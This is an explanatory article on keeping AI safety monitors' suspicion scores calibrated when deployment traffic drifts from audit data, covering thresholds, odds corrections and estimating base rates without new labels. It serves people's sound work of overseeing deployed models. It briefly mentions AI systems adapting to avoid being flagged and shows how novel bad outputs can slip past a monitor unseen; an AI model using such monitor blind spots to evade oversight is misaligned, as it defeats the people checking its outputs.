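# Keeping safety monitor scores calibrated when deployment traffic drifts from audit data

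## What does it mean for a monitor's score to be calibrated, and what depends on it?

Companies that deploy large language models often run a second program, called a monitor, to watch for misuse and misbehaviour. The monitor reads the AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) and gives each output a suspicion score. It flags outputs that score above a set threshold for an audit, in which a reviewer gives each one a trusted label of good or bad. A bad output is one that a careful auditor would judge harmful or against the rules. The developer uses audit data, meaning previously labelled outputs, to set the threshold, and plans the auditors' work on the assumption that new traffic will resemble that data. A monitor is calibrated if each score matches how often outputs with that score are bad, so that about 10% of the outputs scored at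 10% are bad.

Monitors produce and use scores in different ways. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor that rates an AI agent's conduct from 1 to 10, averages several such ratings and calls for an audit when the average reaches a threshold. The operator adjusts the threshold according to how many false alarms human reviewers can handle. A rating of 7 out of 10 can't be interpreted as a probability until someone has compared such ratings with audit labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design with two thresholds. A classifier called a probe scores everything, and the uncertain cases between the thresholds go to a language model that takes more compute.

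Audits are scarce because each takes a qualified person's time, while the volume of outputs grows with the number of users. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops it held and 87 papers it reviewed in 2025. The report lists the cost of human review and the shortage of trusted labels among the main obstacles. Labels often arrive late or not at all. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) formalizes the problem as reviewing as few AI decisions as possible while missing no more than a chosen fraction of the errors. Its methods assume that the auditor is never wrong and that all audits cost the same, as does the example below.

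### A running example

Suppose an AI service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 1,000 are bad. The base rate, the share of outputs that are bad, is 0.1%. The monitor sorts outputs into three score bands.

| Score band | Good outputs | Bad outputs | All outputs | True probability of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 999 (0.1% of good) | 600 (60% of bad) | 1,599 | 37.5% |
| Middle | 19,980 (2%) | 300 (30%) | 20,280 | 1.5% |
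| Low | 978,021 (97.9%) | 100 (10%) | 978,121 | 0.01% |
| Total | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Auditors can read 2,000 outputs a day, so the developer flags the high band and leaves the rest. This policy's false-positive rate, the share of good outputs that get flagged, is 0.1%. Its detection rate, the share of bad outputs that get flagged, is 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, is 37.5%. The first two rates each cover only one class of output, but precision also depends on how common bad outputs are. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a popular summary measure, because it too varies with the share of harmful cases, and misuse is far rarer in practice than in a benchmark.

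Because bad outputs are rare, a monitor also needs a very low false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report detection at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors. On the traffic in the table, a 10% rate would send reviewers 99,900 good outputs a day, when they can read only 2,000.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank bad outputs above good ones. Its usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of about 0.945.

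Either property can exist without the other. A monitor that gave every output a score of 0.1% would be calibrated, since 0.1% of them are bad, but it would be useless for choosing what to audit. If the monitor instead scored the three bands 90%, 50% and 5%, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but a manager who trusted the scores would expect about 1,440 bad outputs in the high band and find 600.

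A well-known example from medicine shows that models can rank patients almost equally well but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and the NICE Framingham model 0.776, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% treatment threshold, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham selected 206.

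The same separation appears in AI moderation. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models decide whether to flag items from seven safety benchmarks, and found all six overconfident. Hu then divided each model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the "flag" probability to the "do not flag" probability) by a single fitted number. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of the items by confidence, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the log-odds and leaves even odds unchanged. About half of Hu's items were harmful, so the corrected probabilities are calibrated for traffic in which about half the items are harmful.

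The dedicated safety classifier that ranks best can also be less well calibrated than another. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, with a range of others. Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking score, 94.06 against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.1384 against 0.0875.

Both of these comparisons use the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all predictions. That average suits a balanced benchmark but can mislead when events are rare. Suppose the monitor in the table reported 90% instead of 37.5% for the high band and was calibrated everywhere else. Every flagged output would have a badly wrong probability, but the expected calibration error would be only about 0.0008, because the high band holds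 0.16% of the traffic.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers describe the most common ways in which scores go wrong. To get them, an analyst takes outputs with known labels and fits the line

log-odds of being bad = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score.

A calibrated score has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means scores are too high overall, and a positive one means they are too low. For example, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.04, outputs scored at 50% are bad 26% of the time. A slope below 1 means scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, a score of 90% should be 80%, and a score of 10% should be 20%. A slope above 1 means scores are not extreme enough. For the intercept to measure only the overall level, the analyst has to hold the slope at 1 while estimating the intercept.

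The values −1.04 and 0.63 come from a heart-disease model that Van Calster and colleagues use as a case study. Its developers built it using data from patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and it overestimated risk at an Austrian hospital where 44% did. The disease rates alone would have suggested that it underestimated risk there. In AI auditing, *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) applies the same line to a score for concealed aims in language models and finds that the score overstates the evidence.

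An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee that every score is right, because they describe a straight line and the actual relationship may curve around it. Van Calster and colleagues therefore distinguish stricter levels of calibration. Moderate calibration means that, at every value of the score, the share of outputs that are bad matches the score, so 10% of outputs scored at 10% are bad. The table's probabilities are true in this sense. Strong calibration would require the same match for every combination of characteristics that a case can have, which they regard as utopian.

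### A true probability and a promised false-positive rate

Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold that a stated share of good outputs, say 0.1%, will exceed. This requires only a sample of good outputs and their scores, which can be in any units. If a monitor labelled the bands 90%, 50% and 5%, all three probabilities would be wrong, but a threshold between the top two bands would still give a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

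*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes how to certify such a threshold. The analyst sorts the scores of independent good cases and picks a threshold near the top of the list, low enough to be useful but high enough to keep the false-positive rate within the limit with 95% confidence. A 5% limit requires at least 59 good cases. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score, and it is too low only if all 59 scores lie below the point that 5% of good cases exceed. The chance of that is 0.95^59, slightly under 5%. The certificate holds for new cases drawn from the same population, but it does not show how many bad outputs the threshold will catch. One monitor Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 bad cases at its 5% setting.

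Anyone who promises a rate must also state its unit, such as a single output or a whole task. Gao calculates that if an agent's task has ten independent chances to trigger an alarm, each with a 5% false-positive rate, 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. The rates in the running example are all per output.

When nearly all of a monitor's scores are at zero or one, there is little choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a safety classifier that reasons in text before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the classifier was held to a false-positive rate of 1%, its detection rate fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

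True probabilities are more informative than a false-positive rate. Someone who knows them can calculate the false-positive rate from unlabelled counts. Here, 62.5% of the 1,599 high-band outputs are good, so about 999 of the 999,000 good outputs are false positives, a rate of 0.1%. Calculating a probability from a false-positive rate also requires the detection rate and the base rate.

### Which decisions need which

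Audit workload depends mainly on the false-positive rate, because nearly all traffic is good. The high band produces 999 false alarms and 600 true ones, within the capacity of 2,000. If the false-positive rate doubled to 0.2%, there would be 1,998 false alarms and the queue would reach 2,598, even with the same number of bad outputs.

The number of bad outputs that auditors should expect to find is the sum of the true probabilities that each output they read is bad, here 1,599 × 37.5%, or about 600. Managers need this figure to judge whether another auditor is worth hiring and to notice when audits find fewer bad outputs than expected.

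A threshold based on costs also needs true probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an audit costs *c*, an unaudited bad output does harm *h*, and an audit prevents all of that harm. Auditing an output costs *c* whether or not it is bad. Leaving it unaudited costs *p* × *h* on average, where *p* is the probability that it is bad. Auditing therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds *c*/*h*. In the running example, the high band is worth auditing if one bad output does more harm than 2.7 audits cost. The figure is 68 audits for the middle band and about 9,800 for the low band.

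Medical researchers write the threshold slightly differently. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* treats missing a cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, which gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The formula adds 1 because it counts the procedure as a harm only for patients who did not need it, whereas an audit uses the same resources whether the output is good or bad. If the procedure were counted as a harm for every patient who had it, a miss would be as harmful as five procedures, and the two formulas would agree.

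Errors in the probabilities directly cause waste under this rule. Suppose a bad output does harm equal to the cost of 50 audits. The threshold is then 2%, above the middle band's true rate of 1.5%. If a monitor scored that band at 3%, a developer with enough auditors would read all 20,280 of the band's outputs. This would prevent harm worth 300 × 50 = 15,000 audits, so the developer would lose the equivalent of 5,280 audits a day.

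If the number of audits is fixed and all bad outputs are equally harmful, a good ranking is enough, because auditors can start at the top and work down until they have used up their audits. A ranking by suspicion alone is not enough when harms differ. An output with a 1.5% chance of being bad and a harm of 100 should be audited before one with a 37.5% chance and a harm of 2, because its expected harm is 1.5 rather than 0.75, but ranking by suspicion would put it second.

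Choosing between monitors requires their error rates and the base rate of harmful content. Hu compares monitors by expected loss, which adds up false alarms and misses, each weighted by how often it can occur and how much it counts. Hu finds that the model OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss when at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors count equally, although it misses 54% of harmful items and falsely flags 9.8% of harmless ones. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, a monitor that flagged nothing would have an even lower expected loss, unless one miss counted for more than about 210 false alarms.

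### How traffic changes

Label shift is a change in the base rate of bad outputs without a change in what good or bad outputs look like. It doesn't change the false-positive or detection rates, but it makes the probabilities in the table wrong.

Covariate shift means the mix of traffic changes while the chance that any given output is bad stays the same. A new coding product could cause it, and the false-positive rate would rise if the monitor tends to score harmless code higher than harmless prose.

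Concept shift is a change in what counts as bad, so that an auditor would give the same output a different label. A revised usage policy causes this kind of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a similar example from credit scoring, a new loan policy.

As defined in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), label shift leaves unchanged how outputs with a given label look, while covariate shift leaves unchanged how likely an output with a given appearance is to have each label. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which also calls label shift "prior probability shift" and "target shift", concludes that under its assumptions data alone cannot distinguish the two. If the high band grew overnight from 1,599 outputs to 3,000, the cause might be more bad outputs or more good ones of a kind that the monitor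 scores highly. Concept shift is generally hard to adapt to, according to *Shift Happens* (2021), because the relation between output and label has changed in an unknown way. Adversarial drift, in which people or AI systems adapt to avoid being flagged, need not fit any of these definitions.

Recalibration, which maps old scores to new probabilities without retraining the monitor, is often the remedy. NIST AI 800-4 offers no settled procedure for deciding when to do it. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly than this report does, to mean any measurement of a deployed system. They describe monitoring's best practices, validated methods and vocabulary as "nascent". Their evidence comes from workshop remarks and published papers, so it shows what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitors fail. Workshop participants asked how to detect that a model has gone stale, what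 deviation from a baseline should trigger a review, how often to re-evaluate, and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

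## What happens to the scores when bad outputs become rarer or more common?

When only the base rate changes, as in label shift, anyone who knows the old and new rates can correct each score with one multiplication.

### The odds correction

The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 37.5% is the same as odds of 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

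odds that an output is bad, given its score = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

A score's likelihood ratio is the share of bad outputs that get it divided by the share of good outputs that get it. In the running example, 60% of bad outputs and 0.1% of good ones fall in the high band, so its likelihood ratio is 600. The ratio is 15 for the middle band and about 0.1 for the low band. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1 to 999 by 600 gives odds of about 0.6 that a high-band output is bad, which is a probability of 37.5%.

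Label shift changes the base-rate odds but not the likelihood ratio. Dividing the equation for the new traffic by the equation for the old traffic therefore cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

Elkan proves an equivalent formula for probabilities, assuming that nothing about the population changes except the base rate. The developer doesn't need to know how often good or bad outputs get a given score, because the old probability and the old base rate already determine the likelihood ratio. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) gives a version for any number of classes. This version multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It would suit a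 monitor that gives separate probabilities for fraud and hacking.

The correction works only if the scores were calibrated at the old base rate. Classifiers are often overconfident, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, and need calibrating first. Suppose the monitor had scored the high band at 90% instead of the correct 37.5%, and bad outputs then became ten times rarer. The correction would lower the score to 47%, but the true figure would be 5.7%.

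### The example at two new base rates

Suppose the service still produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, but the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000 or rises to 1 in 100.

| | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 (audit data) | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs in high band | 1,000 | 999 | 990 |
| Bad outputs in high band | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Flags a day | 1,060 | 1,599 | 6,990 |
| True probability, high band | 5.7% | 37.5% | 86% |
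| True probability, middle band | 0.15% | 1.5% | 13% |
| True probability, low band | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The odds correction gives the same probabilities. When the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000, the correction multiplies all odds by about 0.1, so the high band's odds fall from 0.6 to 0.06, a probability of 5.7%. When the base rate rises to 1 in 100, the correction multiplies all odds by about 10.1, so the high band's odds rise to 6.06, a probability of 86%.

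The detection rate stays at 60% because it depends only on the scores of bad outputs, and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1% because it depends only on the scores of good outputs. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that both rates are unchanged at every threshold, and that the AUROC is unchanged too. Estimates of the two rates from old labelled data therefore remain good, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. The ranking of outputs also stays the same, because multiplying all odds by the same positive number can't change their order.

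Precision and workload do change. When bad outputs become ten times rarer, the auditors' work falls by only a third, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms. The auditors then read about 18 outputs for each bad one they find, up from 2.7. When bad outputs become ten times more common, the monitor raises 6,990 flags, three and a half times the 2,000 that the auditors can review. A rise of two-thirds in bad outputs, to a base rate of 0.17%, would be enough to fill the queue.

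The correction adds the same number to every score on the log-odds scale. If the developer kept the old scores, the calibration slope would still be 1, but the intercept would be about −2.3 at the lower base rate and +2.3 at the higher one. Dividing log-odds by a single number, as Hu did, changes only the slope, so it can't correct the intercept.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau et al., 2023) supports this with an experiment on medical images. Godau and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 classification tasks, then tested them on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the mismatch between development and deployment, and dividing the logits by a single number did not fix it. The error stayed close to zero when they also added a constant for each class and weighted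 the calibration data to match the new class shares. On the 24 tasks with two classes, this recalibration reduced the expected loss from decisions by 25% on average. They created the shifts by subsampling images within each class, so label shift held by design. Their largest ratio of 10 to 1 is also far below the running example's 999 good outputs for each bad one.

### Cost-based thresholds and fixed quotas

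Suppose the harm from one bad output equals the cost of 10 audits, so an output is worth auditing if its probability of being bad exceeds 10%. At the original base rate, the high band is worth auditing but the middle band is not. If the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000, neither band is worth auditing. A developer who still trusted the high band's old score of 37.5% would run 1,060 audits a day to prevent harm equal to the cost of 600, a daily loss of 460 audits. If the base rate rises to 1 in 100, the middle band's true probability of 13% exceeds the threshold, but its old score of 1.5% does not. A developer who trusted the old score would skip 22,800 audits a day and allow harm equal to the cost of 30,000, a daily loss of 7,200 audits if the developer could have hired enough auditors.

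The developer can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. To keep the cutoff at a true probability of 10%, the developer has to raise the threshold on the old scores to about 53% when the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and lower it to about 1.1% when the base rate is 1 in 100. Both approaches select the same outputs, and both require the new base rate, which the developer has to estimate from fresh audits or from the scores themselves. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* cautions that cost calculations of this kind assume that the class shares are known precisely and don't change. When that assumption doesn't hold, it proposes comparing classifiers by their detection and false-positive rates.

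Auditors who read a fixed number of outputs each day need only the ranking, which label shift doesn't change, but the new base rate affects how many bad outputs they catch. When 1 in 100 outputs is bad, they can read only 2,000 of the 6,990 outputs in the high band, and they find about 1,720 of the day's 10,000 bad ones. The monitor still flags 60% of bad outputs, but only 17% reach an auditor. When 1 in 10,000 is bad, the auditors can read the whole high band and 940 outputs from the middle band, but those 940 would include only one or two bad ones.

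Uncorrected scores would also mislead a manager deciding whether to enlarge the quota. If 1 in 100 outputs is bad, the manager would expect about 2,620 bad outputs in the high band, when it contains 6,000. If 1 in 10,000 is bad, the manager would expect about 400, when there are 60.

### Why audit data often start with the wrong base rate

The base rate in the training data can be wrong even if traffic never changes. In the running example, a developer would have to audit about a million randomly sampled outputs to find 1,000 bad ones. Researchers therefore enrich their data with bad cases, and their classifiers may learn probabilities that hold only for the enriched mix.

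The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) was trained on 6,000 benign samples and 4,950 harmful ones. If its scores were calibrated for that mix, a score of 99% would correspond to about 11% in traffic where 0.1% of cases are harmful. Resampling can also change the proportion of harmful cases in a data set before training. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the prompt-response pairs in the training data were harmful, and resampling methods raised this to 20%. A score of 50% that was calibrated for the resampled data would correspond to 13% in the original data.

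Enrichment does little damage if the developer samples at random within each class and records the proportions. Suppose an audit set contains 1,000 bad outputs and 1,000 good ones drawn at random from the running example. On average, the high band would contain 600 bad outputs and 1 good one, so scores fitted to this set would be 99.8% for the high band and 94% for the middle band. Multiplying the odds by 1/999 restores the true values of 37.5% and 1.5%. Fraud analysts make the same kind of correction after discarding legitimate transactions to balance their training data.

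The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-positive rate. A sample of 1,000 good outputs has a 37% chance of containing none from the high band, in which case the fitted score would be 100% and no correction could lower it. If the sample contained two good outputs from that band instead of the expected one, the corrected score would be 23%.

Red-team data, which testers write to provoke bad behaviour, can have almost no safe examples. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) first set a Polish safety classifier's thresholds on part of a red-team benchmark of 520 prompts, 97.1% of which were about crime. The threshold for crime fell to 0.025, and the classifier flagged every safe text as criminal. The fault was hard to see on this benchmark, because a classifier that flagged every prompt only as crime would have scored 0.910 on one common measure, where 1 is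 perfect. They then reset the thresholds on data that included safe text, which cut the false-positive rate to 5.5% but also lowered the classifier's average score across the harm categories on the red-team benchmark from 0.700 to 0.496.

About 62% of the new data was still harmful, so resetting the thresholds didn't give the classifier a realistic base rate. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 5.5% would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. Górski and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on data resembling the training set, so it could be higher on real traffic.

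The odds correction doesn't apply to audits that sample only flagged outputs. In the running example, 37.5% of audited outputs are bad, which is 375 times the base rate of 0.1% for all traffic. The high band's score of 37.5% is still right, because the developer selected these outputs by score, not by label. Correcting it for the lower base rate would wrongly reduce it to 0.1%. The developer also can't tell from these audits how many bad outputs are in the middle and low bands.

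Published benchmark results can have a similar problem even when nobody uses them to set a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a 1% failure rate matters far more in a common category of request than a rare one. It multiplies each category's failure rate by the category's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The results are rough, but they can change which risks look largest.

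### How quickly misuse can change

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found software flaws. A developer who relied on outside reports to update a base rate might therefore have updated it about two months late.

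Neither article gives a number that a developer could put into the odds correction. The NCSC described attacks on organisations, not the share of bad outputs at any one AI service. Attacks using open models on the attackers' own computers would not appear in a commercial provider's traffic, although those using resold access would.

### When is it only the base rate that changes?

Label shift is most plausible when the same kinds of bad output become more or less frequent. Alexandari and colleagues give the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people fall ill but with the same symptoms as before. For a monitor, the equivalent would be more users making the same kinds of harmful request. The attacks described in the NCSC's report partly fit this pattern, since they exploited no new weaknesses. However, automated tools search more exhaustively than people do, so a monitor may receive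 requests that look different even when the attack is an old one.

van Amsterdam explains the difference by the direction of cause and effect. A disease causes its symptoms, so a change in how many people are ill leaves the symptoms of the ill unchanged, and the detection rate should hold while calibration fails. Forecasting a heart attack from age and cholesterol runs the other way, from causes to effect. There a change in the mix of patients should leave calibration intact and alter discrimination.

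A change in traffic can resemble either label shift or covariate shift, depending on what "bad" means. If it means that the user intends fraud, the intention comes first and shapes the text, so the change may be closer to label shift. If it means that the text breaks a written rule, the text determines the label, and the change may be closer to covariate shift.

van Amsterdam tested the idea on published results for 342 heart-disease prediction models. When other researchers tested the models on new patients, the relative change in AUROC had a variance about eight times as high for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones. Only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data included no measurements of calibration, so half of the prediction remains untested. van Amsterdam also notes that the detection and false-positive rates of real diagnostic models do vary with how common the disease is.

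Enforcement can also violate the label shift assumption. If a developer bans the accounts behind flagged outputs, bad outputs become rarer, but those that remain come disproportionately from users whose bad outputs score low. The detection rate then falls along with the base rate.

The correction fails badly when the new bad outputs are of a new kind. Suppose the base rate rises to 1 in 100 because of 9,000 bad outputs that the monitor scores just as it scores good ones. Only 9 of them land in the high band, which now contains 990 good outputs and 609 bad ones. The true probability that an output in this band is bad is 38%, almost the same as before, but a developer who applied the odds correction would raise it to 86%. Of the new bad outputs, 8,811 are in the low band, and the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 6%. Developers couldn't detect the change from the score counts, because each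 band holds as many outputs as it did originally. Auditors reading the high band would find 609 bad outputs a day instead of 600.

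## Can the scores be corrected without new labels?

If only the base rate has changed, a developer can estimate the new rate from unlabelled traffic and use it in the odds correction, without any new audits. Some methods estimate it from the share of outputs that the monitor flags, and others from the monitor's scores. Both do well on standard image benchmarks, but when bad outputs are rare, the error in the estimated rate can be larger than the rate itself.

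### Working back from the flag rate

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had the disease, but one January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes and was trained on data with few cases. The paper's method, black box shift estimation, estimates the true rate from the share of positive predictions and the model's known error rates.

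For a monitor, every flag is either a true alarm or a false one, so

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate.

Rearranging gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

The developer takes the detection and false-positive rates from old audit data and counts the flags in new traffic. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 6,990 of a day's 1,000,000 outputs, a flag rate of 0.699%. The formula gives an estimated base rate of (0.699% − 0.1%) ÷ (60% − 0.1%), or 1%. With more than two classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to items of each true class. The developer then solves one equation per class. Lipton and colleagues found a forerunner of this method in a 1966 epidemiology paper on screening tests.

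The method makes three assumptions. Good outputs and bad outputs must each get flagged at the same rate as in the audit data, which label shift guarantees. The audit data must include every class that occurs in the new traffic. The detection rate must also differ from the false-positive rate, because otherwise the expected number of flags wouldn't depend on how many outputs are bad. The scores don't have to be calibrated, so the method would work with a monitor that rates outputs from 1 to 10.

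### Working back from the scores

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses every score. It looks for the maximum-likelihood base rate, meaning the one that makes the new scores most probable. To find it, they use expectation maximization (EM), a general procedure for data in which something is hidden, in this case the labels. The developer starts from the old base rate and repeats two steps:

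1. Correct every new output's score with the odds correction, using the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next estimate of the base rate.

Suppose the true base rate in the running example has risen from 0.1% to 1%. The first new estimate is the average of the uncorrected scores, 0.31%. Later rounds give 0.58%, 0.79%, 0.90% and 0.95%, and the estimate settles at 1%. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, which rules out an earlier concern of Saerens and colleagues that EM might stop at one.

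EM can be slow when bad outputs are rare. If the base rate has fallen to 0.01%, the estimate is still 0.044% after five rounds and 0.029% after ten, and it takes about 70 rounds to come within 10% of the true value. Each round takes little computation, but a developer who stopped early would overestimate the base rate.

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The confusion matrix probably had larger errors partly because they measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where error rates are usually lower than on new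 data. Although EM's estimates were imperfect, correcting the scores with them at a true share of 10% raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that they got by using the true share.

### Why maximum likelihood needs calibrated scores

EM treats each score as a true probability under the old conditions. If the monitor scored the high band at 90% instead of the correct 37.5%, and the traffic had not changed, EM would estimate a base rate of 0.25%, which is 2.5 times the true rate of 0.1%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 0.1%, because it uses only the number of flags.

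Alexandari and colleagues measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They drew new class proportions at random and had each method estimate the ratio of each class's new share to its old share. The table gives the median squared error, in thousandths, for the most severe shifts they tested with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled photographs.

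| Calibration beforehand | Maximum likelihood (EM) | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Dividing log-odds by one number | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a constant for each class | 0.22 | 1.04 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the confusion matrix. Calibrating by dividing by one number barely helped, but when Alexandari and colleagues also added a constant for each class, EM's error fell to about a fifth of the confusion matrix's. With two classes, this "bias-corrected" calibration amounts to fitting the calibration intercept and slope. They found the same general pattern on other image collections, including photographs of diabetic patients' retinas, although in one retina test EM did better than the confusion matrix even without calibration.

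They also suggest a safeguard for scores that remain slightly wrong. The developer can use the average score on the audit data as the old base rate, instead of the share of bad labels in that data. In the example with the 90% score, the average is 0.18% in both the audit data and the new traffic, so EM would then correctly find no change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, however, reports better results from counting labels, so a developer would do well to try both on old data with known labels.

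Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with very coarse scores. A confusion matrix records only which label the classifier chose, so an output just over the threshold counts the same as one far above it. When they gave maximum likelihood the same coarse information, it did about as well as the confusion-matrix method. With detailed, calibrated scores, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower on simulated data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

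Garg and colleagues also prove that, if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix gives a unique solution, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the true class shares as unlabelled data accumulate. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) offers a newer proof under similar conditions. If the scores are not calibrated, Garg and colleagues' error bound has one part that shrinks with more unlabelled traffic and another that shrinks only with better calibration.

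The most recent of these methods, from *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), needs less exact calibration. It first counts the predicted labels of the outputs the classifier is most confident about. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each score with the class shares counted so far and adding the most likely label to the count. On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected calibration, 2,500 labelled photographs and moderate shifts, the mean squared errors in thousandths were 0.57 for this method, 1.23 for EM and 1.47 for a refined confusion-matrix method. When the scores were uncalibrated and the shifts severe, the confusion-matrix method had much lower error, at 5.27 against 12.62 for the new method and 14.06 for EM.

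This method would fail on the running example. It counts each output's most likely label, and even a high-band output is more likely good than bad, so its first count would include no bad outputs. Its estimate of the base rate would start at zero and stay there. In the same study, correcting scores after a severe shift slightly raised accuracy but lowered the average detection rate across classes, because the classifier missed more items from rare classes.

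### What happens when bad outputs are rare

The most severe simulated shifts on CIFAR-10 made some classes very rare or removed them. But the reported errors are averages over all ten classes, so they barely change when the estimated share of a rare class, the one that matters for a monitor, is several times too high. Suppose the base rate has fallen to 1 in 10,000 and a small change in ordinary traffic has raised the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. Out of a million outputs, the monitor flags 60 bad ones and about 1,100 good ones, a flag rate of 0.116%. A developer who still believed the false-positive rate was 0.10% would calculate a base rate of (0.116% − 0.1%) ÷ 59.9%, or about 0.027%, which is 2.7 times the true rate.

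The next table shows what the formula returns at three base rates if the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 0.10%.

| True base rate | Actual rate 0.10% | Actual rate 0.11% | Actual rate 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.017% | 0.983% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.117% | 0.083% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.027% | −0.007% |

The error is about 0.017 percentage points in every row, because it equals the change in the false-positive rate divided by roughly 0.6. That is trivial compared with a base rate of 1% but larger than a base rate of 0.01%. The formula subtracts the expected number of false alarms and treats all remaining flags as true alarms. At a base rate of 1%, there are 6,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, so a small miscount of the false alarms hardly matters. As the base rate falls towards and then below the false-positive rate, false alarms come to outnumber true ones. At 0.01%, a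 10% rise in false alarms adds 100 flags, more than the 60 true alarms.

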